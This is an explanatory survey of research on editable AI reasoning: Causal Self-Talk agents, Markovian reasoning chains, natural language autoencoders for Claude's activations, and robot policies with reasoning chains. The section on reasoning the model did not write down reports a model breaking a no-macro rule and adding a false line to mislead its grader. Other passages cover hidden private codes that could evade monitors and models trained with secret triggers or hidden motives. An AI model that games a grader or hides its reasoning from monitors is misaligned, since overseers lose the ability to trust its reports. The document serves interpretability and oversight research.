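The agent's messages took two forms. A one-hot message listed the room for each of the four tags as a row of ones and zeros. A language message was a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." Roy and colleagues trained the agent to write messages using the true locations from the simulator as the correct answers. This gave the words their ordinary meaning, and the agent had a reason to use them because of the resets.

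Every reset returned the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. In CST-RL, each step had a 3% chance of a reset, so the agent lost its memory about once every 33 steps, which was slightly longer than it needed to find one duck. Despite this, all the agents eventually earned similarly high rewards.

To measure correlational faithfulness, the researchers recorded, whenever the agent was in the central room, the probability its message assigned to the instructed tag being in the room it visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they replaced the message at the start of each trial with one that put the instructed tag in a random room, and counted how often the agent went to that room next. An agent that ignored the messages would do so about a quarter of the time. Most of these messages were false, so a high score means that the agent will go to the wrong room if the edited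 message puts the tag there.

With one-hot messages, the methods hardly differed in correlational faithfulness. The plain decoder's messages matched the agent's behaviour about as well as those of the agents trained with resets. The methods differed only when the researchers changed the messages. Feeding the decoder's output back into the agent raised causal faithfulness very slightly above chance, an effect that Roy and colleagues call tiny in one place and not measurable in another. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially. These results are averages over five to ten training runs for each method, so they are better supported than the many results described so far that come from single runs.

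Training was harder with sentences, though CST-RL still had a large effect and CST-PD a moderate one. CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning of the task or failed to make it follow its messages. This may be partly because the agent's memory has 512 units, while the one-hot message can take only a few hundred different values and the sentence far fewer. Roy and colleagues suspect that memory reconstruction may not suit agents with very large memories, which would rule it out for most modern agents.

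The researchers also tested whether edits could help the agent, not just redirect it. To get a rough floor and ceiling, they measured its reward when the tags changed places before every trial, which made its memory useless, and when the tags never moved. They then moved the tags before every trial again, but gave the agent a message with the true locations. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk could use this information to earn more reward, and CST-RL was again the most effective. So a person who knew where the ducks were could help the agent by correcting its message, without retraining it.

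Roy and colleagues are cautious about the success of CST-RL because, in DaxDucks, a message helps a forgetful agent to the extent that it gives the right room, so the most useful message is also the most accurate. This won't hold in every environment. A delivery robot that had lost its memory might do better after reading an exaggerated warning about the lift than an accurate one. Reward would then favour the exaggeration, just as it can favour inflated probabilities in Stein's planner. CST-PD is less prone to this problem because it rewards a message for reproducing the agent's actual behaviour.

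### What the resets leave out

In all these experiments, changing the message also meant resetting the agent's memory to the start of the episode, so the agent never had to reconcile a new message with a memory that contradicted it. That conflict is normal when a person corrects an agent in the middle of a task. If someone changes the delivery robot's screen to "The lift is working" while the robot still remembers the sign, we can't tell from the duck experiments whether it will follow the screen or its memory.

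The wipe also means that the message has to contain everything the agent needs. Four tag locations are enough in DaxDucks, but a delivery robot would also need to know which parcels it had dropped off, which doors were locked and who had asked it to wait. Even in DaxDucks, each sentence covers only one tag, so the agent loses what it knew about the other three when its memory is wiped. Roy and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the weaker results with language. They propose resetting to various earlier moments instead of always the first, so that the agent would learn to combine a message with a partial memory, but they did not try it.

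The other limit is that the messages express only beliefs about the world, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room", and the agent must work out its plan from the instruction. A person can send the agent to the blue room by changing the belief, but no message will make it visit the green room first or leave the ducks alone. Stein's explanations have the same limit, because they give estimates of what lies in unseen parts of the building. Both designs let a person edit a reason, such as "because the lift is slow", and rely on the rest of the agent to work out the consequences. This helps when the agent is competent, because it adapts the rest of its route to the new belief without being told how.

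Roy and colleagues expect that the method could extend to goals and plans, given the right training data. Such data are harder to get because the simulator records where the ducks are, but the only record of a plan is what the agent goes on to do, which changes as training changes the agent. Plans also bring back the problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Beliefs about the ducks avoid this problem because writing that the gavagai is in the blue room doesn't move the gavagai, so the message can be wrong and people can check it.

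### Later agents with inner speech

Work since 2022 has taken up parts of this approach. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), which cites Roy and colleagues among its forerunners, describes agents that write themselves rules in words and use them while learning a policy. In a maze task, this helped classical trial-and-error agents, but a text-only agent failed completely. Since the rules guide learning, editing one would presumably affect what the agent learns next more than what it is doing now.

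*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) is closer to Causal Self-Talk. Its agents learn by imitation. A vision-language model describes recorded behaviour in words, and a smaller network learns to produce compressed, numerical versions of such descriptions from the behaviour alone. When the agent runs, it starts with an empty message, generates a new one at fixed intervals, and acts on it. The method is meant to let people steer the agent towards different styles of behaviour. But the agent's own messages are strings of numbers, so a person would need a translation to read or correct them.

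Other researchers have returned to the idea behind EQUAS. *Editable XAI* (2026) reports a study in which people could insert, delete and change the rules that an AI system gave as its explanation. An indicator showed the resulting accuracy as they edited, and they talked through their reasons and difficulties. Such an indicator might have prevented some of the damage from EQUAS users' edits, but it needs examples with known answers, which a robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have.

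This kind of editing is still mostly a goal for agents that learn by trial and error. *CausalXRL* (2026) builds a graph of causes and effects to explain an agent after it has been trained, and domain experts found it useful for interpreting the agent's strategies. The paper proposes, as future work, letting experts edit the graph and see how the policy would change.

### Taking the question away from a language model

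The closest counterpart to the memory reset comes from language models. Before answering, a model often writes a reasoning chain, text in which it works towards an answer. It can still see the original question when it answers, so the chain may be as redundant as the duck agent's message. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) removes the question once the model has written its chain, so the model has to answer from the chain alone.

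Training rewards a chain for making the correct answer more probable than a chain from the untrained model does:

reward = ln p(answer | new chain) − ln p′(answer | untrained model's chain)

Here p is the probability under the model being trained, and p′ is the probability under the untrained copy. A further penalty keeps the model's writing close to its original style. The main results compare this method with similar training in which the model could still see the question. They are given as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

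| Test | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 |
| Long sums | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

Removing the question lowered scores by less than four percentage points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU. The answer to an exam question often depends on its exact wording, which a chain may not preserve.

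The chains also changed. Before training on long sums, the model tended to list the numbers and state a wrong total. Afterwards it added them one at a time and wrote down each running total, which a person can check.

When Viteri and colleagues damaged the chains, for example by deleting text or cutting off the end, the probability of the correct answer fell for both kinds of model. It fell further for the model without the question, so that model depends more on its chain. Such dependence is weaker than causal faithfulness, which would require the answer to change to match a sensible edit. If someone changes 38 to 48 halfway through a sum, a model that reads the whole chain should raise its answer by ten. A model that only copies the last running total would ignore the edit, even though deleting the end of the chain would ruin its answer.

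The model could also hide information in its chains in a private code, which would make them useless to a human editor. Viteri and colleagues checked for this by giving Llama's chains to other models, including GPT-2, which is much weaker and unlikely to decode anything subtle. The chains helped those models too, so the useful content seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

This design avoids the worst drawback of Causal Self-Talk. The model never has access to the question when it answers, in training or in use, so a person can edit the chain without erasing anything first. But the chain has to contain all the information needed, as the duck agent's message did after a reset. Viteri and colleagues aim for chains informative enough to produce the answer, and do not claim that a chain reflects the model's whole internal process. A model could write such a chain after reaching its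 conclusion in some other way.

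## Turning internal activity into text and edited text back into activity

Unlike the methods in the previous section, which retrain a system until it depends on its own text, natural language autoencoders leave the system unchanged. They translate one of its activations into a few short paragraphs of English. They can also translate an edited version of those paragraphs back into numbers, which a researcher then adds to the running model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

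### From numbers to words and back

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is an activation from a language model, and the code is readable text. The method starts from three copies of the same model:

- The target is the model that researchers want to understand. Its weights stay fixed.
- The verbalizer turns one of the target's activations into text, called an explanation.
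- The reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation.

Each explanation describes the target's activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers rescale that activation and insert it into the verbalizer's prompt, in place of the numbers that would normally represent a word. They prompt the verbalizer to describe the activation in four or five snippets of text, without giving it the target's input. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the explanation, and a final learned step converts its last activation into an estimate of the target's original activation.

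Untrained copies can't do this, because a language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training them on summaries. They cut passages off at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. Then they asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read each passage and list the features that a language model would be using to predict what came next. Opus 4.5 saw only the passages, so its summaries were guesses about what the activations contained. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

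The main stage of training needs no summaries. For an activation h, the verbalizer writes an explanation z, and the reconstructor returns an estimate AR(z). The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by gradient descent on this loss. The verbalizer picks words one at a time from a fixed list, and gradients can't pass through those choices, so it learns by reinforcement, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward. For the open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps its output close to the style it learned from the summaries.

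Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the fully trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. The initial summaries and the penalty keep the text readable.

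### From rabbit to mouse

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it usually completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. To test whether the model was using this plan, they edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the results gives a direction:

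Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added this direction to the target's activation at the line break, a technique called steering:

new h = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

At that strength or above, "rabbit" disappeared. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often, in lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But steering succeeded in only about half of the samples, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

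Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. A further test supports the first. When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 behaved as before. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan.

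The edit also gave the model an impossible task, since "mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and the first line was still in its context. That conflict may explain some of the muddled endings. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, writing in the first step of a new route was enough for the network to work out a sensible way to finish it.

The rhyme result has a simpler interpretation. The edited explanation contains "mouse" many times, so the added vector might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, whether or not it had been planning a rhyme.

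### From reward to penalty

The second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a line of code that gave a small reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the code, but almost always gave an even one, such as 42, when the code was present. The model never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did.

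The researchers changed the explanation so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They made the edit at the token that closed the line of code, averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, and added the average at that token only. They repeated this ten times with new explanations. Odd answers were more common than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

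This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edit doesn't contain the new answer. "Even" appears in both versions, and no odd number appears in either. To get from "penalized" to an odd number, the model had to use the changed information when choosing.

It is less certain what the model was using. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The altered state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would affect all of these in the same way. Another gap in the design is that odd numbers were the model's default, so a vector that merely blurred the information about the reward would also have produced more of them, without conveying any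 penalty. The effect was also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers. The researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### Editing a prediction of doubt

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a better-controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Such models often stop to check their work, in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or a similar word. Vitenko trained an autoencoder for this model and applied it at the breaks between paragraphs, where the last part of the explanation predicts what comes next. He replaced that part with a prediction that the model would either double-check or carry on. He then added the difference once, at a quarter of the activation's length, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt. There were 200 breaks of each kind.

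| Added at the break | Doubt where the model had carried on | Doubt where the model had written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit shifted the model's behaviour toward what the new text described, and the random vector had little effect. But the edits usually failed, and the model still expressed doubt in about three-quarters of the cases where the new text predicted that it would carry on. Stronger steering wouldn't have been a clear test, because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

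Vitenko did not test whether the original explanation was necessary. The reconstructor might have produced an equally good vector from a pair of sentences he wrote himself. In that case, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn instructions into steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer's explanation was accurate.

He also averaged the edits from 35 paragraph breaks in one solution into a fixed direction, and added it at each paragraph break after the first 256 tokens of other solutions. On the GSM8K school problems, this shortened the output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, and the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. The edited text did not mention Chinese. A person who checked only whether the model had stopped doubting would have missed the switch to Chinese.

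### False claims in the explanations

The explanation of the couplet quotes a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, but the prompt contained no such line. Such confabulation is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to split explanations of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims about the input text and check each one. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a report on a forum for AI safety research, 64% of claims about themes held up, but only 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details did. In a typical error, the explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle of the period that the passage didn't mention.

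True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for themes and repeated claims. They could check only claims about the input text, because they had no record of the model's reasoning. It isn't known whether a repeated claim about a plan is more reliable than one that appears once.

More training doesn't reduce false claims. In the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims increased. It also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the text didn't support or contradicted more than 75% of their claims. Yet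 a judge given only the explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore contain a lot of information about the activation even when most of its claims are unsupported or false.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained one autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

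| Initial summaries | True claims before main training | True claims after | FVE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's honest guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second system reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, even though hardly any of the claims in its explanations were true. This seems to be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last few words of the passage correctly. A system trained on only the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. These results come from one small model with a reduced set of training texts. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder produced far more true claims but had a lower FVE, 0.61, so reconstruction scores are a poor guide to whether explanations are true.

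Developers can reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The explanations became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. But the judge can check claims only against the text, so this reward doesn't cover claims about what the model intends.

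### Looking for a hidden code

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which word order or punctuation might carry the information while the sentences mean nothing. Someone editing an explanation could then alter the encoded information without knowing it, or rewrite what the text says without affecting the reconstructed activity.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by changing the explanations while keeping their meaning: paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered it much more, but these changes also remove information. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found no sign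 of a code in another released autoencoder. Having an unrelated model reword an explanation moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a different activation's explanation.

The danger isn't imaginary. In early experiments without the initial summaries, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve.

These tests would also miss a code that relies on false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests that the reconstructor may learn which false claims tend to accompany which texts. If explanations of cookery pages regularly included a false claim about Portugal, the mention of Portugal would help the reconstructor identify a cookery page. A paraphrase or a French translation would keep the claim, so the FVE would hardly change.

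### Reasoning that the model did not write down

Despite these errors, the explanations sometimes contain information that the model's own text lacks. During Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the model once had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described reasoning about someone who would grade the work and about using the line to mislead that grader. The model had written nothing about a grader, so a person reading its output would have seen the false statement but not the reason for it.

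Anyone can check the macro and the false line, but the motive comes from the verbalizer's output. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could have guessed a motive from an activation that encoded only the mismatch between the script and the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge in general that the verbalizer may infer more than an activation contains.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the right answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, confirmed this.

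The explanations also helped an AI auditor find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

### Earlier ways of reading activations

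Most earlier systems answered questions about an activation. In LatentQA, Pan and colleagues trained a model on activations from conversations in which they had planted information, such as an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics, so they knew the right answers. Karvonen and colleagues called such models activation oracles and improved them by first training them to recover the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues added a concept bottleneck, which forces each answer to rely on only a few learned concepts.

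All these systems need examples with known answers, which are hard to get for a model's plans or motives. An autoencoder needs no such examples after its initial summaries, and its explanations can mention a subject that nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations showed "Russian" long before the reply began. That led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by as much as 10%, and the oracles sometimes made up answers and stated them confidently.

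The reconstructor is the more important addition for editing, because an activation oracle can only read activations. HyperSteer had already learned to turn written instructions into steering vectors, but it didn't produce explanations for people to edit. Slava Chalnev and Anthropic independently combined the two directions at about the same time.

### Whether words can hold enough

Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, objects that language is coarse and that internal states may not match the things we have words for. The reconstruction scores give this some support. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and the loss may be worse where plans matter most. Vitenko's autoencoder scored 0.63 on web pages and conversations but only 0.30 on written reasoning, which was largely absent from its training data. A model may also be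 unable to put some information into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to state the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

One reply is that explanations can contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read four to eight explanations of its own activations than when it read the document itself. So the explanations contained information that the model had registered but couldn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer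 can't have copied the word from the model's text, though it may have guessed it from the hints.

A better reply for editing comes from the steering formula, which adds a difference to the original activation and so preserves whatever the words left out. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction would discard that information, which may be another reason replacement failed on Opus 4.6. A coarse description can therefore support a useful edit, as long as it covers the part a person wants to change.

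### Whether reconstruction shows that an explanation is true

Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic problem. Suppose an explanation lists apologetic words that an activation responds to, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the list of words alone. The claim about bad news is meant to describe what the activation does, but the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether that is true. If the verbalizer wrote instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Using good reconstruction as evidence that an explanation is true is therefore partly circular, because training rewarded the verbalizer for good reconstruction.

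Denamganaï compared each explanation with explanations of activations from other conversations, and the right one gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons. He then compared each explanation with copies that had one added falsehood about the conversation. The original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time in 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. He counted the verbalizer's own text as the true version, which is generous given how many false claims such texts contain.

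The best way to test an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Training never rewarded the verbalizer for predicting the effects of an edit, so a successful prediction is independent evidence for the explanation. Šekrst and Geld themselves propose changing the claim about what a state does, checking whether the reconstruction changes, and then steering the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim.

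Even a successful edit supports at most the edited claim, and the rest of the explanation could be false. The vector is the difference between two reconstructions, so statements that appear in both versions largely cancel out. When "rabbit" was changed to "mouse", the made-up detail of a white jacket was in both texts, so it had little chance to affect the result.

There is also direct evidence that the explanations are poor at identifying causes. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders and similar tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A person who edits a reason needs this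 kind of information about causes.

### Whose explanation it is

The model that acts (the target) and the model that explains (the verbalizer) are separate, although Anthropic describes the method as training Claude to explain its own activations. The target never writes or reads an explanation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, but training changed its weights, and it took its vocabulary from summaries by another model. Šekrst and Geld regard the verbalizer's output as an outsider's interpretation presented in the first person.

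Africa argues for calling it self-explanation because a copy already has the machinery that gives these activations their effects, while a simpler tool would have to learn from scratch what they mean. But it is doubtful that a copy is needed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a decoder built on the small Qwen3-4B read larger models' activations better than verbalizers matched to those models did, which counts against the copy having privileged access.

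Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that having a separate verbalizer explain a model's plan could help someone checking up on the model. A model that would lie when asked about its plan doesn't write the explanation, and the verbalizer is rewarded for conveying what is in the activation. Africa worries that the two models share too much for the verbalizer to be an independent check.

The separation also means that editing the explanation does not change the plan by itself. If the delivery robot worked this way, changing "corridor" to "lift" in the explanation would do nothing until an engineer ran both versions through the reconstructor, chose a strength and added the difference at the right layer and moment. The robot would not learn to follow edited text, so the engineer would have to repeat the procedure for the next edit.

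## Robots that write out their reasoning before they move

Some robots write a few sentences about the task before they move, then compute the movement partly from those sentences. Editing the sentences can therefore change the movement directly, whereas with an autoencoder an engineer has to convert each text edit into a change in the network's activations by hand.

### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

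These robots run on vision-language-action policies, which are language models that can read images and have been trained further on recordings of robots at work. A policy takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom in the pot", and outputs a movement as tokens. OpenVLA, an openly available policy, describes each arm movement with seven numbers for how the gripper should shift, turn, and open or close. It divides each number's range into 256 intervals and outputs one token per number.

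Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a version of OpenVLA to write a reasoning chain before the tokens for each movement. The chain restates the task, lists a plan, names the current subtask and gives a simple direction such as "move left". It then gives the positions of the gripper and the nearby objects in the picture. This raises the output from 7 tokens per movement to about 350.

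Other AI models wrote the reasoning chains for the training data, which covered more than 2.5 million recorded steps. Software produced the directions in those chains by checking where the arm went over the next four recorded steps and turning that into a phrase. "Move left" therefore usually came before a movement to the left, so the phrase was useful to the policy for predicting the movement.

The policy works in two stages:

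P(chain, movement | picture, instruction) = P(chain | picture, instruction) × P(movement | picture, instruction, chain)

The chain is ordinary text, so software can replace it between the stages and have the policy compute the movement from the new version. But the second stage also receives the picture and the instruction, so the chain may be redundant, as the duck agent's messages were before Roy and colleagues reset its memory.

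### One interruption per attempt

On a real robot arm, the model that wrote out a chain of reasoning had a 66% success rate, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same recordings. The chains also helped explain failures. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, its chain had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver.

To see whether people could correct such mistakes, Zawalski and colleagues chose three of the hardest kinds of task, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup. The policy succeeded at these 32% of the time by itself. The researchers then let a person interrupt each attempt once with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the chain to fit the remark, and the policy used the new chain for the next five steps. With these corrections, the policy succeeded 80% of the time.

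The policies OpenVLA and RT-2-X received the same kind of help, but they had no reasoning chain, so ChatGPT worked the remark into the instruction instead. They improved less, which suggests that the chain is a good place to put a correction, although the policies differed in other ways too.

The test is weaker evidence of how closely the movement follows the text, because the person supplied new information, chose when to supply it, and was always trying to help. Nobody tested whether the robot would also follow a wrong correction. Zawalski and colleagues also warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another, though they found that the written plan and the actions often matched.

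### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested both right and wrong chains in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a chain, computes ten movements from it at once, and then writes a new chain. They ran the tests in LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks such as turning on a stove or putting a wine bottle on a rack.

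The researchers wrote a program that replaces every object name in a text with another from a fixed list and leaves the other words unchanged. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". The four conditions included applying the program to the instruction, to the chain, and to neither. Each condition had 600 episodes, with 20 attempts at each task for each of three random seeds. An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

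| Condition | Instruction | Chain used to compute the movement | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| B | Correct | The policy's own, with names swapped | 76.5% |
| C | Names swapped | Written by the policy from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| D | Same swapped instruction as in C | Written by the policy from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In condition D, the policy ran twice before each set of movements. It first ran with the correct instruction, and the researchers kept the reasoning chain but discarded the movements. It then ran with the swapped instruction and that chain.

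Comparing D with C isolates the effect of the chain, because the instruction and the starting positions were the same. The correct chain raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 31.7 to 63.8, and it helped on all ten tasks. The policy couldn't have worked out what to do from the picture, since all ten goals were possible in the same scene and only the chain identified the right one. The gain varied widely, though. Success rose from 3.3% to 90.0% at turning on the stove, but only from zero to 10.0% at putting the wine bottle on the rack.

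Success was 38.0 points lower in D, where the instruction was wrong but the chain was right, than in the clean runs of A. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, because they expected the chain to carry nearly all the information about which object to use. The instruction may influence the movement directly as well as through the chain, or the conflict between the two texts may disrupt the policy.

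Pairing a correct instruction with a wrong chain lowered the success rate by 20.8 points (B compared with A). The robot may have failed in some of those episodes without obeying the false chain, so Trinh and colleagues watched five recordings of the stove task to see what it did. In three of them, the chain named an object that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table (one chain ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese"), and the robot went for the cream cheese.

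Five recordings of one task are weak evidence, but they affect how the table should be read. Most names on the list belong to objects that LIBERO-Goal doesn't contain, so the false text often described an impossible task. The robot may have done whichever task was possible, whether it came from the instruction or the chain. The 76.5% and 59.3% figures therefore don't show that the instruction has a stronger effect than the chain. Trinh and colleagues don't draw that conclusion either, partly because ten tasks are too few to test it.

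The sizes of these effects are also approximate for two other reasons. Trinh and colleagues didn't test a swapped instruction with an empty chain, so the 47.8 points combine the benefit of removing a wrong chain with that of adding a right one. Their software also duplicated the markers around the chain in B and D but not in A and C. In a check at a single moment, feeding the policy's own chain back in this way changed the next movement by up to about a quarter of its largest shift in position, but they didn't measure the effect on success. The extra markers can't explain why the robot went back to the right goal, because they don't specify a goal.

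### Where the goal comes only from language

Swapping names in the chain did much less harm in the LIBERO benchmark's three other sets of tasks. In earlier runs with a slightly different software setup, the loss was 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal and 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points in the others.

Trinh and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the policy needs language for. LIBERO-Goal is the only set in which language alone determines the goal, and they limit all their claims to tasks of that kind. In one of the other sets, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to use. In another, eight of the nine scenes have just one task each, so a policy that recognises the scene hardly needs the instruction.

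If the delivery robot worked like this, editing its written reasoning might send it to a different office, because nothing in the post room shows where a parcel should go. An edit would probably matter less in a building where the robot had made only one delivery.

### Edits that make no difference

The same policy can look unresponsive in a different test. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA in LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark with changes such as new lighting and distracting objects. The tests kept the correct instruction and replaced only the reasoning chain, using the same 100 episodes each time.

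| Chain | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Accurate | 89% |
| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% |
| Wrong about which object is which | 87% |
| Wrong about where things are | 88% |
| Wrong about what to do next | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences was significant, although a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about ten points. Part of the disagreement with Trinh and colleagues probably comes from the tasks. Their swap lowered scores by about 8 points on average across all four sets, and by much less outside LIBERO-Goal. The results still don't fully agree, because Karnik and colleagues' interval for wrong object names rules out a loss of more than 5 points.

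Editing the chain changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit, but not in a direction that matched the new text. Karnik and colleagues also found that when the policy's own chain described grasping or releasing something, the fingers moved as described 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise hardly moved. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since a chain can mention grasping a bowl while the arm is still on its way there. The opposite movements are harder to dismiss as harmless. After the chain included "release" or "open", the fingers closed almost three times as often as they opened.

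The studies suggest that editing DeepThinkVLA's reasoning chain could sometimes send it to a different object, but that a person shouldn't rely on an edit to make it let go of one.

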